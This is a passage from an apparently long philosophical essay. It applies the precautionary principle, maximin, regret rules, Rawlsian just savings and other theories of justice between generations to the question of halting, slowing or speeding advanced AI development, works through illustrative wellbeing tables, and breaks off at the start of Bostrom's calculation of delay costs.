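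### Whether advanced AI would prevent other disasters

Supporters of a halt could break the tie by comparing the second-worst outcomes. If AI would do nothing about the pandemic, development can end at 20 in two ways and a halt in only one, so a halt ranks higher. If working AI would stop the pandemic, the result changes. The figures below are for generation 1.

| Policy (illustrative) | No disaster threatens | AI would fail | A pandemic comes that working AI would stop | Lowest figure | Largest regret |
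|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 50 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Slow | 52 | 20 | 52 | 20 | 30 |
| Fast | 60 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 30 |

Now the second-lowest figures are 50, 52 and 60, so fast development ranks first. The last column shows regret, the gap between what a policy yields in a situation and what the best policy would have yielded in it. A halt has a regret of 40 if the pandemic comes, because fast development would have given people 60 instead of 20. Some economists prefer to minimise the largest regret, since this counts lost benefits as well as harms. The halt ranks last by this rule, though without the pandemic column it would rank first, with a largest regret of 10 against 30 for each of the other two policies. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects that precaution means avoiding the worst cases, so minimising regret is a different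 aim.

So a lot depends on whether AI would prevent other disasters. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) bases a rough calculation on the guesses that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing extinction or something comparably final, and that each year of safety research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. On those guesses, a year's delay reduces the total risk unless it adds more than about one percentage point of risk from other sources.

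The familiar dangers are far smaller than this. The same report uses estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord to put the risk of such a catastrophe at about 1 in 10,000 per century from all natural causes, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 1,000 from climate change. Together these risks come to about 0.002% a year, so a year's delay removes several hundred times as much risk as it adds. The case for haste has to rest on technologies that barely exist yet, such as forms of synthetic biology that would let a few people kill everyone.

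This would restore the case for building AI soon only if those technologies added more than a percentage point of risk each year, AI could defend people against them, and AI were not what made them dangerous. Price (2023) notes in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that AI may help to create catastrophic risks from other technologies. If AI gives a small group the means to design a virus, halting AI development delays the virus as well as the defence against it.

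The figures of 50% and one point a year are one person's guesses from 2022, and either could be far off, so the reasoning is more useful than the numbers. Safety research probably yields less each year once researchers have solved the easier problems. When another year of research reduces the risk from AI by less than that year's risk of extinction from other causes, further delay makes extinction more likely. The claim that AI would prevent other disasters is therefore a better argument against a permanent halt than against a long pause.

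It also can't justify development under maximin. As long as AI might kill everyone, the worst-case value of building it stays at 20, no matter how many pandemics it would prevent.

### How credible a threat must be

Gardiner tries to avoid paralysis by requiring a threat to be realistic, which excludes far-fetched ones. This only partly answers Sunstein, because he already assumes that regulators ignore risks with no scientific plausibility. His critics' stronger objection is that most precautionary principles apply only to grave dangers, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in Randall's defence, whereas the principle Sunstein attacks applies to any risk to health. If precaution covers only threats to humanity's survival, it doesn't apply to drug approval or arsenic limits, because those risks could kill some people but not everyone.

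Limiting precaution to risks above some threshold answers the objection that it would forbid all risky progress. It doesn't settle the case of AI, where people fear extinction if they build it but could also face extinction if they don't. For precaution to support a halt, the threshold has to be low enough to include the risk from AI and high enough to exclude other extinction risks during the halt.

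The philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. He takes commercial aviation as a guide. With roughly 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. Price suggests one in 10 million as "a very crude upper bound" on an acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species.

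Price uses this figure to decide which risks deserve attention, and he does not call for a halt. The figure would be too low to help as a threshold for maximin. Ord's estimate for natural dangers is 1 in 10,000 per century, or about one in a million per year. That is ten times Price's figure, so asteroids and supervolcanoes would count, and the halt would be back at 20.

Suppose instead that a threat counts only if its probability this century is at least 1%. An AI catastrophe with a probability of 10% would count, natural extinction would not, and the halt would be the safe option again. But supporters of the halt would then have to show that the risk from AI is at least 1%. Price's account of the space shuttle *Challenger* shows how unreliable risk estimates can be, even for an existing machine. NASA's managers aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000 launches, while its engineers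 put the risk at about 1 in 100.

The philosopher David Resnik tries to keep probabilities out of precaution. He asks for "reasonable measures" against threats that are plausible and serious, and judges plausibility by scientific arguments, including whether a hypothesis is coherent, explains the evidence and has precedents or close analogies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a threat can be plausible in this sense even if people think it almost impossible. An AI catastrophe may well pass this test, but nuclear war would probably pass more easily, since two cities have already suffered nuclear attacks and no AI has ever taken control of a country. Resnik's test makes it reasonable to worry about AI without estimating a probability, but it doesn't show that halting AI development would be safe.

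### Consistency, proportionality and consent

The philosopher Daniel Steel asks that a precaution be proportional to the threat, without fixing one threshold for every case. His proportionality has two requirements, consistency and efficiency. To be consistent, the version of the principle used to justify a measure must not also condemn it. To be efficient, people should choose the least costly measure that passes this test.

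Suppose a government adopts a rule to prevent any threat of extinction with a probability of at least 0.1%. The government estimates the risk of extinction from AI at 10%, so the rule requires a halt. But it also believes that a halt would create a 1% risk of extinction from a pandemic that AI would have prevented. The rule therefore also forbids the halt, so the halt fails the test of consistency. If the government raises the threshold to 5%, the rule still requires the halt and no longer forbids it.

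Steel's requirement removes the contradiction, but the government now needs an estimate for each danger, and in this example it simply acts against the larger one. Randall gets much the same result by requiring that a precaution not raise the overall level of threat. Both proposals seem sensible, but they make precaution much more like an ordinary comparison of risks.

Efficiency also makes a halt harder to justify. If compulsory testing and slower development brought the risk from AI down to 4%, they would also satisfy the 5% rule. When it works, slow development gives generation 1 a wellbeing of 52, compared with 50 under a halt, so the government would have to choose slow development. A halt would be justified only if no option that sacrificed less wellbeing brought the risk below the threshold.

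Steel also answers critics who dismiss the weak, Rio-style principle as empty. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reads it as barring governments from using decision procedures that lead to inaction whenever knowledge is incomplete. Cost-benefit analysis needs numerical probabilities, so it fails this test where nobody has them. A government that accepted Steel's reading could not delay rules on AI until experts agreed on the odds, but it would still have to decide what the rules should say.

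Some philosophers deny that the dangers of acting and of not acting count equally. Stephen John argues that governments' duty not to harm their people outweighs their duty to do them good. On this view, it's worse to approve an AI system that kills people than to miss out on one that would have saved them, which would break the tie in favour of a halt. The distinction is less clear when a government uses force to stop people from building something that would have protected them, because such a ban looks more like a harm than a failure to help.

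Consent is a firmer basis for distinguishing between risks. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar draw on an argument by Anton Petrenko and Dan McArthur about Russian roulette. A person may choose to play it, but nobody may aim the gun at someone else's head and play without permission, even if the chance of a shot is one in many millions. Developers of advanced AI expose eight billion people to a risk that few of them have accepted, whereas no developer or government is responsible for exposing them to the risk of an asteroid impact.

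Taken literally, this test would also forbid driving, because drivers put pedestrians at a tiny risk without asking them. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar avoid that result by treating precaution as a political norm that holds unless it conflicts with another political norm. On this view, the lack of consent is a strong reason to restrain developers, but other public goals could outweigh it. The lack of consent is also a reason to ask people for it, which a legislature could do without halting development.

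### Options open to unpleasant surprises

In 2013 the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin proposed limiting precaution to choices between a well-understood option and one whose results depend heavily on things nobody has thought of. If most surprises are unpleasant, a regulator who counts only the known risks will underestimate the dangers of the unfamiliar option. This seems to fit AI well, because people know roughly what life without advanced AI is like.

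Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, gave the idea a mathematical form in November 2026. They list the situations that the chooser can foresee and add a leftover one, *r*, for everything else. Each situation has a weight μ between 0 and 1, which expresses how far the chooser regards it as a real possibility. The weights are not probabilities and need not add up to one. Nobody knows how well an option would do in *r*, but the chooser may be able to set limits. Suppose that in *r* the safe option would be better than the unfamiliar one by at least δ₁ and at most δ₂. Let *A* be the advantage of the unfamiliar option in the foreseen situations, each multiplied by its weight. If the chooser adds up weighted results, then:

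- The safe option wins if μ(*r*) × δ₁ is greater than *A*.
- The unfamiliar option wins if μ(*r*) × δ₂ is less than *A*.
- In between, the rule gives no answer.

For the wellbeing of generation 1, for example, slow development is 2 points better than a halt if it works and 30 points worse if it fails. If success has a weight of 1 and the foreseen kinds of failure have a weight of 0.02, then *A* is 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. Suppose also that a surprise would leave people between 10 and 30 points worse off than a halt.

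| Weight on surprises, μ(*r*) | μ(*r*) × 10 | μ(*r*) × 30 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 1.2 | Slow development |
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 3.0 | No answer |
| 0.20 | 2.0 | 6.0 | Halt |

This version of precaution doesn't forbid every new technology. A new aircraft may surprise its engineers, but it can kill at most the people on board and some on the ground, so δ₂ is small compared with the benefits. This version of precaution also counts the gains from AI, which maximin ignores. Dominitz and Manski tried a weighted form of maximin but set it aside because it often failed their tests for a reasonable rule. For example, when people took a situation more seriously, weighted maximin could stop selecting the option that was best in that situation.

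The weakness is the assumption that surprises will be unpleasant and will come mainly from one option. Dominitz and Manski apply the idea to climate change, where deep cuts in emissions are a fairly natural choice for the safe option. It's less clear that a halt is the safe option for AI. Some surprises could be what Sunstein calls miracles. A worldwide halt lasting decades would itself be new, and nobody knows what governments would do to enforce it or what secret projects would produce. If a surprise could leave people better off with AI than under a halt, δ₁ is negative, and the first condition can never favour the halt as long as *A* is positive. Choosing the weight is no easier, because people have to say how seriously they take events they can't describe.

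### One release or fifty

All these replies assume that people know which decision they are judging. The philosopher Johanna Thoma has pointed out that applying precaution can lead to opposite conclusions about a single act and a series of such acts. Kate Vredenburgh (2025) applies this to AI in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. Each new model may add too little risk to justify precaution, even though the whole series adds enough.

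Suppose that precaution applies when the risk of catastrophe is at least 1%, and that each new model carries a risk of 0.5%. A company assessing a single release would find it below the threshold. But if there are 50 releases and the risks are independent, the probability that none leads to catastrophe is 0.995^50, or about 0.78, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 22%. Nobody approved that total risk, and no single release seemed decisive, since the fiftieth, for example, adds only about 0.4 percentage points.

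Vredenburgh thinks that precaution applied to a single release would probably require the company to go ahead, because the risk is tiny and the benefits are substantial. Applied to the whole series of releases, it would probably recommend caution. The precautionary principle does not determine which scope is right. She expects culture and politics to settle that, and given how politicians have handled climate change, she doubts they will look far enough ahead to ban powerful AI.

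The 22% figure assumes that the models' risks are independent. If all 50 models share one hidden flaw, so that either all of them would cause a catastrophe or none would, the risk for the series is still only 0.5%, and the first safe release is good evidence about the rest. At the other extreme, the total could be as high as 25%. The actual risk is probably somewhere between, since new models resemble old ones but can also do things the old ones couldn't, so a clean record with weak models may be weak evidence about strong ones.

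Vredenburgh adds that some dangers build up without any single system being dangerous. She borrows a distinction from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh between decisive risks, which come from one abrupt event, and accumulative risks, in which many systems gradually weaken institutions until a shock makes them collapse. Before the financial crisis, banks reduced their cash reserves for decades without apparent trouble because a bank that ran short could borrow from another, but the lack of failures did not mean the banks were safe. Central banks now run stress tests to estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock, and Vredenburgh suggests that researchers develop similar tests for society's dependence on AI.

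A limit on the total risk would deal with the scope problem. If a government allowed at most a 1% chance of catastrophe over 50 releases, each release could carry a risk of about 0.02%, a twenty-fifth of the original figure. Such a limit requires someone with authority over all the developers, because a company that controls only its own models cannot limit the total risk. It also requires a guess at how many releases there will be, and a way to measure risks that small.

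The same scope has to apply to a halt. One year without AI might involve a 0.1% risk of some other catastrophe that AI would have prevented, which is below the 1% threshold, but over a century the risk would be about 9.5%. Comparing a whole series of AI releases with one year of halting, or one release with a century of halting, would decide the answer in advance. The scope problem therefore supports oversight of the whole AI programme more clearly than it supports a ban.

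### If extinction is not the worst case

The argument so far has treated extinction as the worst outcome. Vredenburgh argues that a future in which people survive with terrible lives could be just as bad. Such a future could presumably also be worse, in which case choosing by the worst case leads to a conclusion that few supporters of a halt would want to accept.

Suppose that any policy under which humanity survives might lead to a very long future of misery, for instance under a permanent dictatorship. That future is then the worst outcome of halting AI development, of developing it slowly and of developing it fast. Only a policy that makes extinction certain has a better worst outcome, so unrestricted maximin would select that policy.

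Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that a much milder concern for bad outcomes can lead to a similar conclusion. He directs this argument at longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to secure a long future for humanity and make it a good one. Longtermists usually rely on expected value. Pettigrew accepts their view of what is good but replaces expected value with a rule from the philosopher Lara Buchak, which lets a cautious person give extra weight to worse outcomes.

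In Buchak's rule, the weight of an outcome is *R*(chance of doing at least that well) − *R*(chance of doing better), where *R* adjusts probabilities. If *R*(*x*) = *x*, the rule gives ordinary expected value. Pettigrew uses *R*(*x*) = *x*ᵏ, with *k* about 1.5 or higher. This represents moderate caution, roughly that of a birdwatcher who would rather be sure of seeing 35 new species than take an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The table gives his invented values and probabilities, and the resulting weights when *k* is 1.5. One unit of value is a year of extremely happy human life.

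| Future | Value | Probability | Weight for the cautious chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 0.3 in 10 million |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1.5 in 10 million |

The happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, but the cautious chooser gives it only about a fifth of the weight given to the miserable one. The happiness and the misery are equal in size, so the misery outweighs the happiness. Pettigrew then compares a charity that lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 with one that raises it by the same amount. The first charity adds the equivalent of about a billion years of extremely happy life in expected value. The second charity is better under Buchak's rule, because extinction removes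 the chance of long misery.

Pettigrew extends the conclusion to people who are not cautious themselves. Suppose eight hikers have roped themselves together, and their leader must decide alone whether to attempt a dangerous climb. Five of them would accept the risk and three would not. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because someone who exposes others to serious harm should give extra weight to the wishes of the more cautious. Most people are fairly cautious, so on this principle even a bold philanthropist might have to support extinction.

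Pettigrew doesn't recommend this. He expects many readers to treat the conclusion as proof that one of the premises is wrong, and says he doesn't know which. One candidate is the measure of value, which counts only human pleasure and pain. Art and knowledge might make the happy future better without making the miserable one worse. When *k* is 1.5, the conclusion reverses if such goods multiply the value of the happy future by more than 2.5, but when *k* is 1.6, even a factor of 8 isn't enough.

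Changing the probability of extinction doesn't affect the ranking. The ranking can change, however, if the charities also spend money on making good futures more likely and bad ones less likely. When *k* is 1.5, a small improvement in those odds is enough to put the charity that prevents extinction ahead, although a more cautious chooser needs a larger one. For AI policy, this would mean paying as much attention to who controls powerful systems and how they use them as to whether humanity survives them.

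A plausibility threshold would also help, but it would have to be fairly high. Pettigrew gives long misery a probability of 1 in 10 million, the same level that Price proposes as the highest acceptable risk from AI. A threshold of 1% would exclude long misery, but one low enough to include an extinction risk of 1 in 10 million would include long misery too.

A rule against killing people without their consent would block the conclusion whatever the numbers, but it would do so by limiting what people may do to prevent the worst outcome. Rawls's conditions also block it, at least for maximin, because they require the cautious option to guarantee an acceptable minimum, and extinction does not. Supporters of a halt can use this reply only if they also accept Rawls's condition about gains, which is the hardest for them to meet.

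## Theory of justice between generations: which generation is worst off

Rawls's condition about gains is hard for a halt to meet because working AI could help so many people, most of whom have not been born. It is a question of justice between generations whether the present generation owes those people the benefits of AI or only a world in which they can live decently. Some supporters of restraint would give priority to the worst-off generation. Rawls rejected that priority as a rule for how much each generation should save for later ones, because it would have kept every generation as poor as the earliest one.

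### Why maximin forbids saving for the future

Each generation consumes part of what it produces and can save the rest for later generations, in the form of buildings, machines, schools and research. Saving makes later generations richer, so the earliest generation is the worst off. HET Website's *Intertemporal Justice* writes the maximin rule for this case as

S = minimum over *t* of *U*ₜ(*C*ₜ),

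where *C*ₜ is what generation *t* consumes and *U*ₜ is the wellbeing it gets from consuming it. The best policy is the one with the highest S. Suppose that two generations could each have a wellbeing of 50, or that the earlier one could give up 2 points and thereby raise the later one to 70. The sacrifice lowers the minimum from 50 to 48, so maximin forbids it. As long as population and technology stay the same, the just rate of saving is zero.

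The economist Kenneth Arrow worked out what happens when they change. Zero saving in a growing population would spread the same machines over more workers and make later people poorer. According to Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, maximin then requires just enough saving to prevent this:

saving rate = population growth rate × (capital ÷ yearly output).

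If the population grows by 1% a year and a country's capital is worth three years' output, the country should save 3% of its output. But if inventions will make later generations richer even without saving, the present generation should run down its capital for its own benefit. Arrow notes that simple utilitarianism leads to the other extreme, where the living should save nearly everything because they are a tiny fraction of everyone who will live over thousands of years.

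According to the HET Website, Jan Tinbergen in 1960 and Robert Solow in 1974 also noticed that maximin leads to zero saving. Solow's rule for a growing population sets investment equal to the population growth rate times the existing capital, so that each new worker has the same equipment as the old ones. Dividing both sides by output gives Arrow's formula. But Solow thought it ridiculous to assume that a population could grow forever in a world with finite natural resources.

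If people today expected AI to make their grandchildren much richer, Arrow's reasoning would, oddly, allow them to wear out roads and power stations without replacing them. It would also count against expensive safety work that benefited only later generations.

### The just savings principle

Under Rawls's just savings principle, each generation must preserve just institutions and pass on enough capital to maintain them. A poor generation has to save a smaller share of its income than a rich one. Picchio (2024) explains in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth* that this duty has two stages. A society accumulates capital until it has firmly established just institutions. After that it only has to maintain them, and later generations have no claim in justice to a higher standard of living. Rawls therefore accepted that an economy could stop growing, an idea he took from John Stuart Mill.

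The just savings principle also limits the difference principle. On Picchio's account, a society may not raise the living standards of its least advantaged members at the expense of just institutions for future generations. The difference principle doesn't require growth. Picchio imagines three policies that would give the least and most advantaged groups 3 and 3, 4 and 6, or 5 and 12. The least advantaged do best under the third, but Rawls's later work allows a society to reject it if, for example, people don't want to work that hard.

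Rawls had trouble explaining why people behind the veil of ignorance would agree to save at all. They all belong to the same generation, though they don't know which, and nothing they decide can change what their ancestors saved. If they care only about themselves, they will keep everything they have inherited. In 1971 Rawls addressed this by assuming that they care about their descendants, as parents do. Arrow objected that this adds altruism to a theory that otherwise does without it, and that it seems to make parents alone responsible for paying for schools.

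Concern for descendants can also produce plans that nobody carries out. Suppose a generation cares most about its children and grandchildren, and plans for them to live well by leaving less for later people. When the grandchildren grow up, they will care about their own children and abandon the plan. Arrow doubted that the resulting "sawtooth pattern" matched any intuitive idea of justice. According to the HET Website, Guillermo Calvo answered him in 1978 by finding a consistent plan in a standard growth model. A two-generation pause in AI development could have the same problem, because the people who begin it can't bind the people who would have to continue it.

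In his later work, Rawls replaced the appeal to family feeling with a test. People should choose the savings principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed, and their own generation has to follow it too. Someone who doesn't know when she will live wouldn't want her ancestors to have consumed everything, but she also wouldn't want a principle so demanding that her own generation could hardly bear it.

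Critics object that this test ignores the earliest generation, which has to save but has no ancestors to benefit from. Picchio defends the test, but thinks that people who use it must be reasoning by maximax, which means choosing the option with the best possible outcome. A person who hopes to live late in history, after many generations have saved, has reason to want those generations to save a lot. Picchio argues that such people would choose a principle requiring continual economic growth, which Rawls had tried to avoid.

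Gaspart and Gosseries (2007), in *Are generational savings unjust?*, come close to the opposite conclusion. They base the duty to accumulate capital on the priority of basic liberties, since a very poor society cannot afford the institutions that protect them. For a society that already has just institutions, they apply the difference principle between generations after all. Each generation should then follow the rule

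capital per person passed on = capital per person inherited.

On some egalitarian views, a generation that leaves less than it inherited is unjust to later people, and one that leaves more is also unjust, at least at first sight, because the surplus could have helped the worst-off people alive at the time. Gosseries (2008), in *Theories of intergenerational justice*, contrasts these views with a sufficientarian reading of sustainability, on which later generations need only have enough.

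Philosophers who hold these views would disagree about whether the present generation owes its descendants AI. If Picchio is right, a rich society that gave up AI forever would probably wrong its descendants by denying them growth. On Rawls's view it would not, as long as just institutions survived. Gaspart and Gosseries could even object to developing AI if doing so burdened today's poor and mainly benefited richer people in the future.

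### The worst-off generation in the illustrative table

In the table of AI policies, generation 1 is the worst off whenever humanity survives, because later generations always get more. If everyone knew that AI would work, priority for the worst-off generation would favour fast development, which gives 60 to generation 1 rather than 52 or 50. If everyone knew that AI would fail, generation 1 would end up at 20, and the same priority would favour a halt.

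Since nobody knows which outcome will happen, which generation is worst off depends on when the probabilities are applied. One method is to calculate each generation's expected wellbeing and then find the lowest. Generation 1's expected values are those already given, so fast development beats a halt if its chance of failure is below 25%, and slow development beats a halt if its chance of failure is below 6.25%. The table below adds the later generations, again with a 30% chance of failure for fast development and 5% for slow.

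| Policy | Generation 1 | Generation 2, if it exists | Generation 3, if it exists | Lowest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 50 | 55 | 60 | 50 |
| Slow | 50.4 | 80 | 95 | 50.4 |
| Fast | 48 | 90 | 95 | 48 |

Slow development ranks first. But a person who looks for the worst outcome, and then for the worst-off generation in it, always chooses the halt. Priority for the worst-off generation therefore supports a halt only for people who also refuse to use probabilities.

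Scoring people who never exist at zero makes little difference, though it is hard to count them as badly off. If *p* is the chance that fast development fails, generation 2 would then have an expected wellbeing of 90 × (1 − *p*), which is lower than generation 1's 60 − 40*p* only if *p* is above 60%. At 60% both figures are 36, already well below the halt's 50.

What happens without AI matters much more. Porter and Gibbons point out in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* that Rawls seems to expect each generation to do better than the one before, and never considers how just savings would work if later generations were worse off. Suppose wellbeing under a halt falls from 50 to 45 and then to 40, perhaps because the climate gets worse. Generation 3 is then the worst off under a halt, and fast development beats a halt as long as its chance of failure is below 50%. The limit for slow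 development rises to 37.5%.

AI could also make later generations worse off without killing anyone. If a few people used it to take power and generation 3 got only 30, the lowest figure for fast development would be at most 30, and a halt would be the maximin choice even if there were no chance of extinction.

The timing of a catastrophe matters too. Suppose that generation 1 gets its 60 whatever happens, but a hidden flaw in the systems it builds has probability *p* of killing generation 2, leaving it at 20 instead of 90. Generation 2's expected wellbeing is then 90 − 70*p*. The lowest expected figure stays above 50 until *p* reaches about 57%, so under this method, people today could expose their children to an even chance of extinction. That is hard to defend, especially as the children have no say. The problem arises because the method averages a generation's good and bad futures before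 comparing it with other generations.

A different method avoids this by taking the worst-off generation's figure in each possible outcome and averaging those figures. In this example the lowest figure is 60 if the systems work and 20 if they kill generation 2. The average is 60 − 40*p*, so fast development again beats a halt only if *p* is below 25%.

### A chance of extinction in a Rawlsian model

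In 2010 Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre, in *Intergenerational justice when future worlds are uncertain*, used this second method in an economic model. They imagine an observer who judges whole histories of humanity. In each period there is a probability *p* that humanity dies out, and nothing the observer does can change it. The Rawlsian observer values a history by the wellbeing of its worst-off generation, so the value of a plan is

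*p* × [*u*₁ + (1 − *p*) × min(*u*₁, *u*₂) + (1 − *p*)² × min(*u*₁, *u*₂, *u*₃) + …],

where *u*₁ is the first generation's wellbeing, *u*₂ the second's, and so on. A utilitarian observer adds up the wellbeing of every generation that lives. The value of a plan is then *u*₁ + (1 − *p*)*u*₂ + (1 − *p*)²*u*₃ + …, in which later generations count for less only because they may never exist.

Llavador and colleagues first consider an economy in which people produce nothing and share out a fixed stock of a resource. The two observers then choose the same plan, which never gives a later generation more than an earlier one. For example, if wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption and *p* is 10%, the first generation gets 10% of the stock, the second 9% and the third 8.1%. Using more of the resource early makes sense because nobody can use what is left after extinction.

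The result changes when people can produce goods, invest in machines and educate their successors. Let ξ be the amount of skilled labour that the next generation gains from each unit of skilled labour spent on teaching. If (1 − *p*) × ξ is at least 1, and the economy starts with the right proportion of skills to machines, the Rawlsian observer can ignore the risk of extinction. Every generation gets the same wellbeing, at the highest level the economy could sustain forever. This is because when a teacher takes a day off, the next generation loses ξ days of skilled work. Even after allowing for the chance that there is no next generation, the expected loss is at least as large as the day gained.

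Llavador and colleagues estimate that ξ is about 20 if 5% of the workforce teaches. The observer could then ignore any risk of extinction up to 95% per generation. The actual risk is presumably far lower, since they consider 0.1% a year a reasonable assumption.

AI policy still has to consider extinction, because the theorem is about a risk that nobody can change. Given such a risk, it implies that people should go on educating their children as if humanity will last. But the decision about AI is largely about how much risk to create. Llavador and colleagues warn that people's policies may well change the probability of survival, and that maximin is more open to criticism when they do.

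One such criticism came from the economists Klaus Nehring, Andreu Mas-Colell and Geir Asheim. The Rawlsian observer prefers a history in which four generations each have a wellbeing of 50 to one in which a fifth generation follows with 49, because the shorter history has a higher minimum. This preference is harmless while the chance of extinction is fixed, but when people can influence that chance, it becomes a reason to let humanity die out before a slightly worse-off generation is born.

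Nehring suggested multiplying the lowest wellbeing by the number of generations that live. The table below applies his suggestion to the AI policies, counting three generations if humanity survives and one if AI fails.

| Policy | Value if it works | Value if it fails | Chance of failure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 3 × 50 = 150 | – | – | 150 |
| Slow | 3 × 52 = 156 | 1 × 20 = 20 | 5% | 149.2 |
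| Fast | 3 × 60 = 180 | 1 × 20 = 20 | 30% | 132 |

The halt now narrowly beats slow development. Slow development is better only if its chance of failure is below about 4.4%, instead of 6.25%, and for fast development the limit falls from 25% to 18.75%. With a very long future instead of three generations, the limits fall to about 3.8% and 16.7%. They don't approach zero, because AI that works also raises the minimum for all those generations. Counting the length of human history therefore strengthens the case for restraint only moderately.

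Nehring's formula would also rank a hundred generations of barely tolerable lives, each with a wellbeing of 2, above three generations at 60, because the first scores 200 and the second 180. The philosopher Derek Parfit called a similar result the "repugnant conclusion", and Llavador and colleagues accept that the formula could lead to it if people could influence how long humanity lasts. They therefore also consider formulas that give the number of generations only part of this weight. In the AI example, the halt ranks above slow development if the weight is more than a third of Nehring's.

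### Whether just savings requires restraint

Porter and Gibbons ask what Rawls's own theory implies about existential risk. They define an existential catastrophe as one that permanently destroys people's ability to develop a sense of justice and pursue their own idea of a good life. This includes extinction and oppression that humanity could never escape. They focus on democracy, and argue that people behind the veil of ignorance have some reason not to make it a requirement of justice, because voters and politicians tend to neglect distant dangers and nobody knows which political system would best prevent catastrophes. They don't claim that this reason outweighs the reasons for democracy.

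The premise that matters for AI is Porter and Gibbons's claim that people behind the veil would be "greatly concerned" to reduce existential risk. They derive it mainly from Rawls's later savings test, since no generation would want earlier ones to have left it facing a high risk of extinction. They also point out that Rawls expects each generation to carry its share of the burden of preserving a just society, which nobody can do for descendants who will never live. Rawls ranks a duty to meet people's basic needs above even equal liberties, because a starving person can make little use of rights. A catastrophe that kills people leaves them unable to use their rights at all.

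Porter and Gibbons add that people would want to reduce the risk even if they cared only about their own generation. They cite Ord's estimate that the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century is about 1 in 6. A person behind the veil would have reason to worry even if the true risk were a tenth of that.

This argument doesn't extend directly to AI, because people behind the veil may use only general facts that are well established and uncontroversial. Porter and Gibbons count the possibility of a catastrophic nuclear war, asteroid impact or engineered pandemic as such a fact, but consider it open to debate whether AI with the wrong goals poses an existential risk. This may not matter much, because people behind the veil choose general principles, and a later generation could apply a principle about existential risk to AI when it had enough evidence. That generation would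 still have to judge how large the risk was, and Rawls's theory doesn't help with that estimate.

A more serious difficulty is that anyone who asks what earlier generations should have done already knows that those generations survived long enough to have descendants. If they took large risks with dangerous technologies, those risks did not end in extinction. The person asking may be glad they took them, because she enjoys the benefits and would never have existed if humanity had died out. Rawls's test could therefore favour recklessness if it is applied literally to extinction.

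Porter and Gibbons discuss a related objection, that extinction harms merely possible people, whom the people behind the veil don't represent. They reply that duties to the future arise from fair cooperation over time and don't depend on duties to particular individuals. A generation that passes on an ever higher probability of catastrophe is not cooperating fairly. This reply is convincing when one generation creates a danger and another has to live with it. If a flaw in today's AI systems could kill generation 2, the members of that generation would exist and would wish that their parents had been more careful. At an even chance of death, they could expect 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 20 = 55, which is no more than a halt would give them. They therefore have a complaint under the savings test, even though the lowest expected figure still favours fast development.

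The reply is weaker if a catastrophe kills generation 1 before anyone else is born. The people who die have an obvious complaint, but the savings test adds little to it.

Rawls's principle of just savings, his account of what generations owe each other, provides a better argument for restraint. A society with secure, just institutions has to preserve them, but it doesn't have to make its descendants richer. If a wellbeing of 50 is enough to maintain such institutions, generation 1 doesn't owe later generations the 90 or 95 that AI might give them. It does owe them the institutions, which an AI catastrophe would destroy. The principle therefore gives a reason, which maximin doesn't, to count later generations in the possible loss but not in the possible gain. Generation 1 also can't excuse the danger by pointing to what AI would do for its own poorest members, because Rawls gives just savings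 priority over the difference principle.

How much restraint this requires is less clear. If just savings ruled out every risk to just institutions, however small, it would have the fault Harsanyi found in maximin. But a savings principle sets a reasonable burden for each generation, and a rich society has to bear more than a poor one. By analogy, rich countries should give up more of AI's early benefits to allow for delay and safety work. In the illustrative table, if AI works, generation 1 gets 8 points less under slow development than under fast. That seems a fair sacrifice for cutting the chance of failure from 30% to 5%.

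A halt leaves generation 1 only 2 points worse off than slow development that works, so the burden alone doesn't show that a halt would be too much to ask. The choice between them depends on whether slow development's remaining 5% chance of destroying everything is acceptable, and the savings principle doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. Unlike maximin, the principle gives a reason to prefer slow development to fast, because a lower chance of failure makes just institutions more likely to survive.

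The argument also assumes that just institutions already exist and would last without AI. Many people live under governments that deny them basic liberties or are too poor to protect those liberties. Rawls still requires their societies to save, and AI might help them establish just institutions sooner. If Picchio is right about continual growth, rich societies would also owe their descendants some of the benefits that a permanent halt would prevent. A temporary delay is easier to defend on either view because later generations would still receive those benefits, although people who died during the delay would not.

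## Calculations of what delay costs people alive now

Any delay to advanced AI does the most harm to people who die before the delay ends. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to calculate when this harm outweighs the extra safety gained by waiting. He leaves "superintelligence" undefined, but has in mind AI that could cure every disease and reverse ageing. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence isn't safe either. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

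Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view. This is unusual for him, since his earlier work helped found longtermism.

### Launching at once or never

Suppose that people alive now have 40 years left on average, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth minus its median age. Suppose also that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and at that rate a person would live for another 1/0.0007 years, or roughly 1,400. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

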